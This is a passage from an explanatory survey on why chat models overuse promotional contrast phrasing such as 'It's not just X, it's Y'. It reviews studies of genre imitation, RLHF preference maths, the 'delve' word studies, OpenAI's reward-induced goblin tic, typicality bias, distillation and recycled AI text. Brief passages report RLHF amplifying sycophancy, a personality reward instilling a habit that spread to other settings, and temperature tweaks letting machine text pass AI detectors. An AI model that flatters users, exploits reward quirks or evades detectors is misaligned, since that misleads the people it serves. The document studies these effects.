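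The counting method may be a bigger problem. When Boggia and a second annotator checked the Italian version of the program by hand, 82% of its matches in model text were real corrections, but only 17% in human text were. People often write "not" and "but" near each other without correcting anything. Boggia didn't check the English version this way. If it made the same errors, the true rates for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, and the apparent underuse would almost disappear. In oratory, the excess would grow from about twofold to about elevenfold. These figures are only illustrative, because the check covered Italian and only 26 passages of model text, but they show that the apparent agreement in other genres could also be an error.

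Promotional copy, the genre that matters most here, has no human baseline because Boggia had no suitable public-domain texts. Claude's rate of 26.4 works out to about one contrast in every 380 words. Imitation could explain all of it only if human copywriters use the construction more often than Mill or the presidents did, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Boggia's Italian experiments give mixed support to the advertising explanation. Before Boggia tried to reduce the habit, the three Claude models used the construction 32.3 times per 10,000 words in promotional copy, 39.6 times in oratory and 56.9 times in argumentative essays. The human rate for Italian argument was about 12, so the models greatly overused the construction in a genre other than advertising, although the human figure comes from a single eighteenth-century writer, Cesare Beccaria. In two smaller runs, with only two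 prompts per genre, promotional copy had the highest rate, so the order of the genres isn't reliable.

### Product descriptions, advertisements and interface text

The best direct comparison of product descriptions uses old models. In *Machine Generated Product Advertisements*, Ghosh (2024) compared the existing descriptions of 100 products on Amazon with new ones by ChatGPT-4, GPT-2, a small Gemma model and a small Llama model. A program counted persuasive and emotional words from fixed lists, along with phrases that urge the reader to act.

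The human descriptions scored highest on all three measures. Persuasive words made up 7.7% of the human text, 6.2% of ChatGPT-4's and no more than 2.3% of any other model's. The human text was also easier to read, at a seventh-grade level compared with almost tenth grade for ChatGPT-4. In 2024, the best model in the comparison used slightly less sales vocabulary than the people who wrote Amazon listings, which fits imitation better than overuse. When Ghosh gave the smaller models a sample description to follow, calls to action nearly doubled for both Gemma and Llama, but the number of persuasive words changed little, so the models copied some features of the genre and missed others.

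However, a word list can't detect a phrase like "This isn't just a calendar", so a description could score low for persuasive vocabulary and still consist entirely of contrasts and grand claims. Current models also write very differently from ChatGPT-4, and Amazon listings may be more promotional than a typical software company's website.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) measured how readers responded to advertisements tailored to their personalities. Advertisements written by a language model received 51.14% of the clicks, and those written by people received 48.86%. Readers high in openness gave the products almost identical ratings with the two kinds of advertisement, 4.14 and 4.13. A model that had learned the genre well should get results like these, but so might one that exaggerated the genre's habits, if readers didn't mind. The results don't show how often either kind of advertisement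 used a particular phrase.

None of these studies tested interface text, and the OpenAI and Anthropic instructions that call for plain wording there don't show how often the models fail to use it. A researcher could have one model write a headline, the text for an empty screen and an error message for the same product, then compare each with the wording of real apps from before ChatGPT. If the model were simply imitating human writing, its error messages should be about as plain as the ones in those apps.

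### Why the habits also appear where nobody is selling anything

The style also appears in research papers and casual answers, where it should be rare if it comes from advertising, because those prompts do little to elicit ad copy. GPT-6 Sol, for example, overused "rather than" in research papers. In a typical casual case from Huxiu, someone who has been tired asks whether skipping the gym will make them lose muscle. The chatbot replies that they aren't lazy and that their body needs rest, although they never said they were lazy.

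Genre conditioning has even more trouble explaining revised text, because the prompt already contains a passage in the right style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts by people with versions that models had paraphrased. The models' versions had more commas, fewer brackets and usually a less varied vocabulary. Together, the features compared accounted for 29% of the variance between human and model-revised text. The study shows that models change a text's style even when they have a good example to follow, but it doesn't show that they turn science into advertising, because these features aren't promotional. The paper suggests that some of this stylistic bias comes from human feedback and some from exposure to polished text.

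Supporters of the advertising explanation can answer that training a model as an assistant may give it one register for every task. The example answers usually sound upbeat, polished and eager to help, much like a company's website. After enough such training, promotional phrasing could remain likely even when the prompt is about physics or muscle loss. Boggia cites a study by Reinhart and colleagues that is consistent with this. It found that models trained to follow instructions write less like humans than base models do.

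The Claude models used the contrasts Boggia counted only 1.3 times per 10,000 words in informal answers but 33.5 times in speeches, so they don't write everything in quite the same register. Assistant training might strengthen particular habits in some genres and not in others. Boggia's program didn't count "rather than", so a model could score low in informal answers and still overuse that phrase in them.

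According to this reply, the phrases come from advertising, but assistant training causes them to spread to other kinds of writing. If so, a base model should write slogans on a sales page and ordinary academic prose in a research paper, and slogans should appear in the research paper only after the developer has trained the model as an assistant.

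## The view that training on human preferences rewards the style

If assistant training spreads promotional phrasing to other kinds of writing, it may do so when people choose between answers. On this view, people comparing two answers quickly tend to pick the one that sounds more insightful, and training turns that slight preference into a habit of the model. Boggia thinks this is probably the decisive cause of the contrast construction, because raters like answers that sound confident and few things sound as confident as a correction that ends on a grander word. Boggia admits that this is an inference, since it extends findings about single words to a whole construction and Boggia measured no model from before preference training.

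### How raters compare answers

A rater usually sees two answers side by side and marks a preference on a scale. In early Anthropic work that Lambert describes, the scale had eight steps and no tie option, but the reward model learned only which answer won. A rater who finds one headline slightly catchier therefore has the same effect on the training data as one who rejects a plainly wrong answer.

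Lambert also lists known biases in these choices. Length and formatting sway raters, and the beginning of an answer influences them disproportionately. This last bias could matter for product copy, which often opens with the slogan.

Product copy also gives a rater little to judge besides style. Nobody can check two descriptions of an imaginary calendar app for accuracy, and the rater never learns which one would sell more subscriptions, so style may decide the choice. An error message is easier to judge on substance, because a rater can see whether it explains what went wrong. Preference training might therefore have a stronger promotional effect on headlines than on error messages. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Lambert reports, no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and collection methods as of 2026.

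Raters also judge answers only against each other. If both answers open with a slogan, the rater still has to pick one, and the developer doesn't learn whether a plain opening would have won. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, so once that model opens most of its product descriptions with a slogan, raters will seldom see a plain opening.

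### From a slight lean to a habit

For each pair of answers, the reward model's training minimizes

loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

where r is the score. The loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and shrinks toward zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Suppose that raters see many pairs that differ only in one phrase, and that they choose the version with the phrase 57% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the phrase is worth about 0.3 points.

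RLHF then maximizes the chat model's average score minus a penalty for change:

average r(y) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and it is zero if they haven't moved at all. A small β allows more change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, starts from the exact solution to this trade-off:

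p(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p0(y) is the probability of answer y under the starting model, p(y) is its probability after ideal training, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

As an idealized example, suppose that the starting model uses "not just" in 2% of its product descriptions and that raters prefer descriptions with the phrase 57% to 43%, which gives the phrase 0.3 extra points. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and that descriptions with and without the phrase are otherwise equally good. Training then multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20. The odds rise from 2:98 to about 40:98, so the phrase appears in about 29% of descriptions, more than fourteen times the original share.

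The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of descriptions with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 89% |

The same arithmetic applies when a phrase lowers the reward. With β at 0.1, a 0.3-point penalty cuts the phrase's frequency from 2% to about 0.1%, so a change in what developers reward could remove a habit quickly.

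Preference training multiplies a phrase's starting probability, so it can't produce a phrase whose probability is zero. The starting probability has to come from something else, and advertising in the pre-training data is an obvious candidate. The model could learn slogans by imitating that advertising, and preference training could then make them more common than they are in human copy, which is hard to explain by imitation alone.

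In practice, answers with slogans also differ from answers without them in other ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out the mathematics for a different habit, agreeing with the user. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of change depends on the covariance between the behavior and the learned reward in the starting model's answers. For slogans, this roughly means that they become more common if answers with them score higher on average than answers without them, even if the slogans aren't the reason. For example, if longer or warmer answers score higher and also tend to contain slogans, slogans will become more common too. Like the worked example, this analysis assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, and real training has neither.

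### The search for the cause of "delve"

The most direct tests of this view concern single words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that became more common between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words with an obvious reason for the increase, such as "omicron", which left 50. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 to summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the original writers had, including "delves" and "underscores".

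Looking for causes, Juzek and Ward found that the 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific preprints than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model probably wasn't just repeating its training data. But nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what those data were, and none of the collections Juzek and Ward checked consists of marketing copy. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that AI-written slogans come from advertising in the training data.

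To test the role of model architecture and algorithms, one study compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one before and one after assistant training. It measured how predictable a text was to each version, with lower scores meaning more predictable. For the base version, human abstracts and ChatGPT's abstracts were about equally predictable (1.616 and 1.633). For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable (0.886, against 1.051 for the human ones). The two versions share an architecture, so the difference must come from later training. That training included both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the test can't separate their effects. It also can't isolate the effect of the 21 words studied, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways too.

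Finally, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 participants in India, showed them pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and asked which they preferred. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174).

Participants preferred the alternatives to abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence (p = 0.023). For the other pairs, they leaned very slightly, and not significantly, toward the overused words. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also blame their method, which required ChatGPT to work the overused words in. Having to include "surpasses", for example, makes an abstract worse if the paper doesn't describe one thing surpassing another.

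### A second experiment with raters

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, fixed several of these problems. They cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue each first half. The Instruct version had assistant training, including DPO, and the Base version did not. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the Base version's text to 124.9 in the Instruct version's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the Base version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the people who wrote the real second halves.

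For the rating experiment, Juzek and Ward had the Instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve" and scored the rest, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more between the Base and Instruct models. They then paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract, matched for length, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. Selecting among generated versions avoided forcing unsuitable words into the text.

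One study recruited 400 people, chosen to resemble the workers whom AI companies hire. Ninety percent were from African countries where English is widely used, and the rest were from Southeast Asia. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions, participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for even this small lean is weaker than the main test suggests. That test (p < 0.01) treats every rating as independent, although each person could contribute up to 20. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4%, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the usual margin of error. Juzek and Ward report a very small p-value for this analysis, but it comes from comparing 52.4% with zero when the relevant comparison is with 50%.

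If the lean is real, the formula gives a rough estimate of its possible effect. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies a phrase's odds of appearing by 2.6, which takes it from 2% of answers to about 5%. A 29-fold rise like that of "underscore" would need a β of about 0.03, and the lean toward any one word is probably smaller, since the pairs differed in many words. Repeated training could make up some of the shortfall. Lambert notes that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. If each round of training starts from the previous round's model and raters keep the same taste, three rounds would multiply the odds by about 18.

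Real raters might also favor the style more strongly than the participants did. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. But they excluded nearly half of the possible ratings, largely because participants failed attention checks or answered too fast, and those participants may have been the ones who most resembled rushed workers. The study also paid about $15 an hour, while the Reuters Institute puts the usual rate for this work at less than $2.

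The word "nuanced" complicates this view. It had the largest increase of any word in the Llama comparison, but participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward, who hadn't planned this comparison, suggest that the word stood out, as "delve" had. If people turn against a word once they associate it with chatbots, fresh preference data should make it fade, and "delve" did fade. But "Not just X, it's Y" is now at least as notorious, and OpenAI's newest model still overuses corrective phrasing. The reward explanation fits this only if OpenAI's raters still like the milder forms, or if something other than current human taste determines the reward.

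This experiment has two further limits as evidence about the contrast construction. Juzek and Ward point out that sentences like "It's not about X, it's about Y" might have been more common in the high-scoring versions and won some of the votes. A quick inspection showed no such pattern, but they couldn't rule it out. They also attribute the difference between the two Llama models to preference training because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse. In the Mandarin models that Peng and colleagues examined, however, the contrast construction was already more frequent after supervised fine-tuning. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* provides more direct support. It found that "not only", "not just" or "not merely X but Y" raised an answer's odds of winning in all four preference datasets it examined.

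### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. This is the clearest documented cause of any chatbot tic, though the tic is a different one from promotional language.

The first signs came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

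Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a prompt telling the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. The prompt's instruction to be playful explained part of this difference.

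OpenAI then examined how the reward signals used in training had scored answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins rose with the prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The model learns to mention creatures because those answers earn a reward, some of the answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model imitates them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

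In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy option. It also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered them out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

In this case, a reward for playfulness favored a specific verbal habit that nobody had asked for, and the habit then appeared where the reward didn't apply. The preference view depends on both steps, and the case shows that they can happen. A reward for polished or confident writing could favor contrast slogans in the same way. If the model learned to use them in headlines, they could also appear in error messages.

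The case is limited as evidence, though, because OpenAI doesn't say that human raters liked goblins. It describes the source only as a reward signal designed for the personality. The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favored creatures, but not by how much. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward. Most importantly, the goblins were concentrated in one rare setting, which made them easy to trace. Contrast constructions appear in several companies' products and in many genres, so a single misjudged reward is a less likely cause of them.

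### Regional English

Journalist Alex Hern proposed a more specific cause in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, a Guardian newsletter from April 2024. AI companies outsource much of their rating work to English-speaking countries with low wages. Hern argued that business writers in Nigeria use "delve" much more than those in England or the United States, so workers there could have taught ChatGPT their formal English by rating answers or writing model answers for it to imitate. Willison called this "a pretty solid theory" in a blog post about the newsletter but added no measurements.

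Juzek and Ward checked the theory in their first study with the International Corpus of English, a set of matched samples from different countries. They found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any variety. This leaves Hern's suggestion unsupported but doesn't refute it, because most of the samples contain only about one million words, too few to reliably compare words that people use a few times per million. The second study doesn't settle the question either, because nearly all the participants came from one continent and it had no comparison group from Britain or America.

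The theory that the style comes from raters' African English is weaker for product copy, because American advertisers were using contrast slogans decades before anyone rated a chatbot's answers. Chat models also overuse the equivalent contrast construction in Mandarin, where African English is an unlikely influence. Regional vocabulary could still explain an individual word such as "delve".

### A preference for familiar text

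Raters might instead favor whatever sounds familiar, wherever they come from. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base it on psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. They put it into the reward as follows:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p0(y)

The first term is the answer's true quality. The second increases with the probability that the starting model assigns to the answer, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure how typical the text is. If α is positive, raters score more typical text higher even when the quality is the same.

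They tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5, another base model.

Substituting this reward into the earlier solution gives

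p(y) ∝ p0(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Because γ is greater than one, training makes the starting model's most likely answers even more likely. Suppose four openings for a product page are equally good and the starting model gives them probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. With γ at 3, the probability of the first opening rises to 73%. The estimates of α can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers measured typicality per token in the data and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

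The effect should be strongest when many answers are about equally good, because typicality then breaks the tie. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a chat model asked for a joke about coffee responded five times in a row with the same pun about getting mugged. Headlines are similar. A base model trained on many sales pages may assign a stock slogan only a small probability, but one still higher than that of any original headline. Typicality bias would then make the slogan the standard answer.

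Zhang and colleagues also recovered some of the variety by asking for several answers with their probabilities. This raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with a direct request, so some of the base model's range evidently survives assistant training. However, the researchers didn't count slogans, and a varied set of headlines could still all be slogans.

A preference for typical text explains why AI writing sounds the same better than it explains why models overuse particular words. Such a preference should usually make rare words rarer, but "nuanced", which was very rare in Llama Base's text, was more than 80 times as common in the Instruct model's. Clark and colleagues also found that all nine of the most advanced models they studied used more uncommon word sequences than people do. Raters may reward both familiar sentence patterns and impressive vocabulary,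 but then a preference for typical text wouldn't fully explain the style.

Raters may also not be the main reason chat models lose variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three lines of Olmo 3, an open model whose developer publishes its training data and checkpoints. Two of them went through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data, and ended up with different amounts of diversity. A model's variety therefore depends on the examples it imitates as well as on raters' preferences.

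### Rewards that need no raters

Dense writing may come from rewards that don't depend on human preferences. Clark and colleagues think that training on mathematics and code encourages it, because the reward depends on the right answer and the model has limited space to reach it. Saying that a software bug "bites", for example, takes fewer tokens than saying that it "causes an issue". To test the idea, they fine-tuned a model with a penalty for length. The model learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent constructions, and it did the same with constructions that hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning.

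This could explain why models use human verbs with abstract nouns in coding sessions. It fits promotional copy less well, because a penalty on length should favor the plain version. A storage warning about ideas that "deserve room to grow" is longer than an instruction to delete some files.

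## The view that word prediction and recycled AI text produce the style

Because a chat model chooses one token at a time, it could produce contrasts such as "not just X but Y" even if no rater or reward favored them. Several experts gave Oremus this explanation. After "This is", there are many ways to describe a product directly, but each could turn out wrong or dull. "Not just" is safer because it suits almost any product. X can then be an obvious word, such as "calendar". Only Y has to be striking, so the model in effect puts off choosing the right word until the sentence has supplied more context.

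### Thirty descriptions and one "not just"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "not just" has a 10% chance of following "This is" on a product page, and that thirty direct descriptions have a 3% chance each. Together the direct descriptions have a 90% chance, but "not just" is more than three times as likely as any one of them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in multiple-choice tasks. Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", share its probability, so each wording scores lower than the idea as a whole.

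The effect on the model's writing depends on a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probability p of each option to

p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the formula squares them and rescales the results to add up to 1. "Not just" gets 0.10², or 0.01, and the thirty descriptions together get 30 × 0.03², or 0.027. The chance of "not just" is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.027), or about 27%.

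| Temperature | Chance of "not just" | Chance of each direct description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.4% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.7% |
| 0 (always the likeliest option) | 100% | 0% |

Hedging leads to overuse only if something sharpens the probabilities in this way. If this explanation is right, a base model should overuse the contrast at low temperature but not at a temperature of 1.

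The example also depends on choosing one word at a time. Suppose that ten equally likely endings can follow "not just", while each direct description already completes the sentence. Each complete contrast then has a 1% chance, compared with 3% for each direct description. Squaring the probabilities of whole sentences would reduce the contrasts' combined share from 10% to less than 4%. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues proposed differs from the example in this respect, because their formula sharpens the probabilities of whole answers.

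### Tests at low temperature

Hedging could explain how the habit starts, because it doesn't depend on earlier AI text. But nobody seems to have counted contrasts in a base model's writing at different temperatures, and the most closely related evidence is mixed.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compared models at temperatures of 0 and 1 and found no systematic effect on broad grammatical style. One exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in a mode that continues a text without chat instructions. It stayed close to human style at a temperature of 1 but ranked second to last in the whole comparison at 0. This drop fits the hedging account, but the model had already gone through RLHF, and the benchmark doesn't measure slogans.

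Other familiar signs of AI writing become rarer at low temperature. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) compared text that GPT-2, an early base model, wrote by always choosing the most likely token with text it wrote by sampling more freely. In the first set, connectives such as "however" appeared about 5% as often as in the second, and em dashes almost disappeared.

Text can also seem machine-written without a low temperature. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their assistant versions continue the same human passages at a temperature of 1. One AI detector flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the assistants'. Writing one token at a time doesn't seem to be enough to cause the habit either, since Peng and colleagues found that ten of twelve open models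 that write this way used the Mandarin contrast at most slightly more than half as often as humans. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) gives some indirect support for a role of temperature, because raising it made 86 of 100 machine-written samples that a detector had caught pass as human.

Another problem is that hedging explains only contrasts that start with the denial. In "a pause, not a setback", the model has already written "a pause" before it writes "not", so the denial does not postpone that choice. The same is true of "X rather than Y". These two forms grew the most in research papers.

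### AI text in new training data

Recycling AI output could make the habit hard to remove, whatever started it. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at Pangram, told Oremus that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which reinforces the older models' habits. The computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty added that some developers use LLM judges alongside human raters or in place of them. If the judges also favor the construction, the result is what Chakrabarty called "a very vicious loop". Peng and colleagues found that two LLM judges do favor it.

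The web contains plenty of AI text to recycle. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. Unlike Pew Research Center's figures, these estimates are corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which include many small businesses, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. Product copy from small companies is therefore probably among the more heavily affected kinds of web text.

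Suppose AI text uses a contrast three times as often as human text, as Pangram estimates for "not just X but Y", and makes up 24% of a new training set. The average rate in that set is 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 3, or about 1.5 times the human rate. A model that copied the set perfectly would use the contrast about half as often as the older models did. If its output then replaced theirs on the web, the next model's rate would be about 1.1 times the human rate, and the habit would fade.

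The outcome is different if assistant training triples whatever rate the base model has learned. The first model, trained only on human text, ends up at 3 times the human rate. The second reaches 4.4 times and the third 5.5, and the rate eventually levels off at about 8. In this sketch, assistant training causes the habit, and recycling preserves and enlarges it. Real training sets are messier, because developers filter web pages and a page with some AI text may also contain human writing.

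Models also copy imperfectly, so retraining can change their style without any reward. Liu trained five small base models on their own output and followed each through eleven generations, including the original. By the last generation, GPT-2 used connectives 126% more often, hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more often and em dashes 29% more often. Question marks fell by 92% and exclamation marks, the most obviously promotional feature Liu counted, by 99%. A control run on human text didn't produce the same overall pattern. This is good evidence that recycling alone can strengthen some tics, but Liu didn't count contrasts.

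In a second experiment, models drifted away from slogans. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, had eight small base models write texts for a shared pool, retrained each original model on the pool, and repeated this for five generations. Common function words, such as "the", "is" and "a", fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words, and the remaining words grew longer. "This is not just a calendar" consists largely of short function words, so the models were moving toward a different kind of prose. Even when one model supplied 90% of the pool, the others didn't move closer to its style. Replacing a quarter or half of the pool with human text slowed the drift.

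Both experiments recycled text from base models, whereas much of the AI text on the web comes from chat models. If that text is already making base models less humanlike, base models trained without it should imitate human style better. The stylistic benchmark paper describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model free of AI-written training data. That model imitated human style well, but the base version of Llama 3.1, which may have learned from AI text, did even better. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, however, when the web contained much less AI text than it does now.

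### Training on another model's answers

Developers also recycle AI text deliberately through distillation, in which they fine-tune a new model (the student) on answers from an existing model (the teacher). The evidence that a student's style comes from its teacher is much stronger than the evidence that models get their style from AI text on the web.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replaced each word in a model's answers with its part of speech. "A new calendar" and "a quiet evening" both become article, adjective, noun. The researchers counted sequences of three to five of these labels, then compared the patterns of each student, a model trained on another model's answers, with those of several possible teachers. They tested twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.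 The method identified R1 as the teacher every time, for both math and conversation prompts, although ten of the twelve had since been trained further without new R1 answers. It did not pick R1 for the two base models from before the distillation.

Jang and colleagues also followed thirteen series of public checkpoints. The teacher's patterns appeared immediately after fine-tuning on its answers and remained detectable at every later checkpoint, including those after preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The same thing happened in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write from left to right. A model can therefore pick up another model's sentence patterns without the word-by-word hedging that Oremus describes. An earlier study, *Who Taught You That?* (2025), also found that grammatical patterns usually identify a teacher better than exact word sequences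 do.

Neither study counted contrasts such as "This isn't just X, it's Y", but their methods detect recurring sentence patterns of this kind. Distillation could therefore pass the habit from one model to the next. The first teacher model must have acquired it some other way, just as a reward produced OpenAI's goblin references before they entered the fine-tuning data.

Developers can keep a model from inheriting some of these habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to a set of math problems contained the phrase "Let's solve this step by step". It also cites earlier work in which a customized prompt suppressed such habits in the answers used for training. The same approach might work for taglines if the developer knows which patterns to exclude.

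### Prose that displays its reasoning

Another possible cause is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In Cybernetic Forests' *It's Not Just X. It's Y*, Salvaggio writes of this method, "I suspect it's why we see 'It's not X, it's Y' so often." The model solves a math problem by writing in the kind of language people use when they think aloud. Training then makes the model more likely to use the language that most often led to correct answers.

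Salvaggio illustrates this with two friends trying to remember which day they saw a weird dog. One suggests Thursday, but the other was out of town then. They try Wednesday, because it was a friend's birthday, then remember that the party was on Friday and that they saw the dog on the way there. Each rejected day narrows the possibilities, a process Salvaggio calls "its-not-x-its-y-ing". Words such as "suppose", "alternatively" and "wait" can also introduce exceptions and contrasts. Salvaggio doesn't consider the construction bad writing, and argues that it is so useful for thinking that people mistake its power for the model's own capacity for thought.

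Claude users call a similar style "Claudish". A blog post on slhck.info lists "It's not X, it's Y" among its simplest forms, followed by compressed half-sentences full of jargon. In the worst cases it describes, Claude revises a report as if every reader had seen the previous version. In one revised heading, Claude wrote that a cause had been "misstated", though a new reader wouldn't know what the original statement was. The blogger describes this as "an AI proving its reasoning rather than informing a reader" and assumes that reinforcement learning on code edits is responsible, since programmers find a list of changes useful.

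If this is right, it could explain why so many contrasts reject an idea that nobody has raised. In the conversation about the dog, every rejected day had been a real possibility. A model might similarly write "calendar" in its working notes, then replace it with something broader. If the correction carried over into the headline, a visitor would read "This isn't just a calendar" without having seen the notes that gave the contrast a purpose. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

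Researchers have tested earlier parts of the argument. Tsilivis et al. (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, found that adding reinforcement learning after next-token prediction helps models learn through longer responses. Pan, Chen and colleagues cite research showing that the quality of a model's reasoning depends heavily on a few tokens at points where the next word is especially uncertain. Salvaggio expects words such as "suppose" at these points.

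It is more doubtful that the effects of training on math carry over to product copy. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports that training on checkable tasks has only limited benefits for open-ended work, such as outlining an essay. That finding is about skill, though, and a verbal habit could spread further. It is also hard to test this on finished models because, as Lambert points out, models with a lot of this training still go through a lot of RLHF.

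The timing suggests that training on checkable tasks strengthened the habit but didn't start it. Lambert dates the major advance in reasoning models to the end of 2024, when Barron's counts of "it's not just X, it's Y" in corporate documents were already rising. The later rise of "rather than" fits the timing of that advance better. GPT-4o, which predates the advance, didn't overuse the phrase in research papers, but GPT-5.6 Sol did. Many other things changed between those two models, though.

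A controlled experiment could separate the causes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a model trained on chains of symbol rewrites, then rewarded only for correct final answers. The researchers knew exactly what the model had seen, so they could check every step it produced. Someone could run a similar experiment with ordinary text: fix the rate of contrasts in the training data, reward only correct answers to math problems, and count the contrasts in the model's product descriptions before and after the reward training.

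## The view that the phrases are a deliberate watermark

Imitation, raters' preferences and word-by-word prediction would all produce the promotional style by accident. According to the watermark explanation, companies made the phrases common on purpose. People discussing this idea mix up three claims: that companies planted the phrases, that the phrases happen to give AI text away, and that companies should keep or add something recognizable. The way real text watermarks work is the best evidence against the claim that companies planted the phrases.

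### Who makes each claim

The claim that companies planted the phrases has few named defenders. In *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*, an April 2025 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter called photonthug imagined companies setting "shibboleths", words that give away who is speaking, through the system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that comes before a conversation. But businesses that build products on a model usually write those instructions themselves, so much of their text would lack such a mark.

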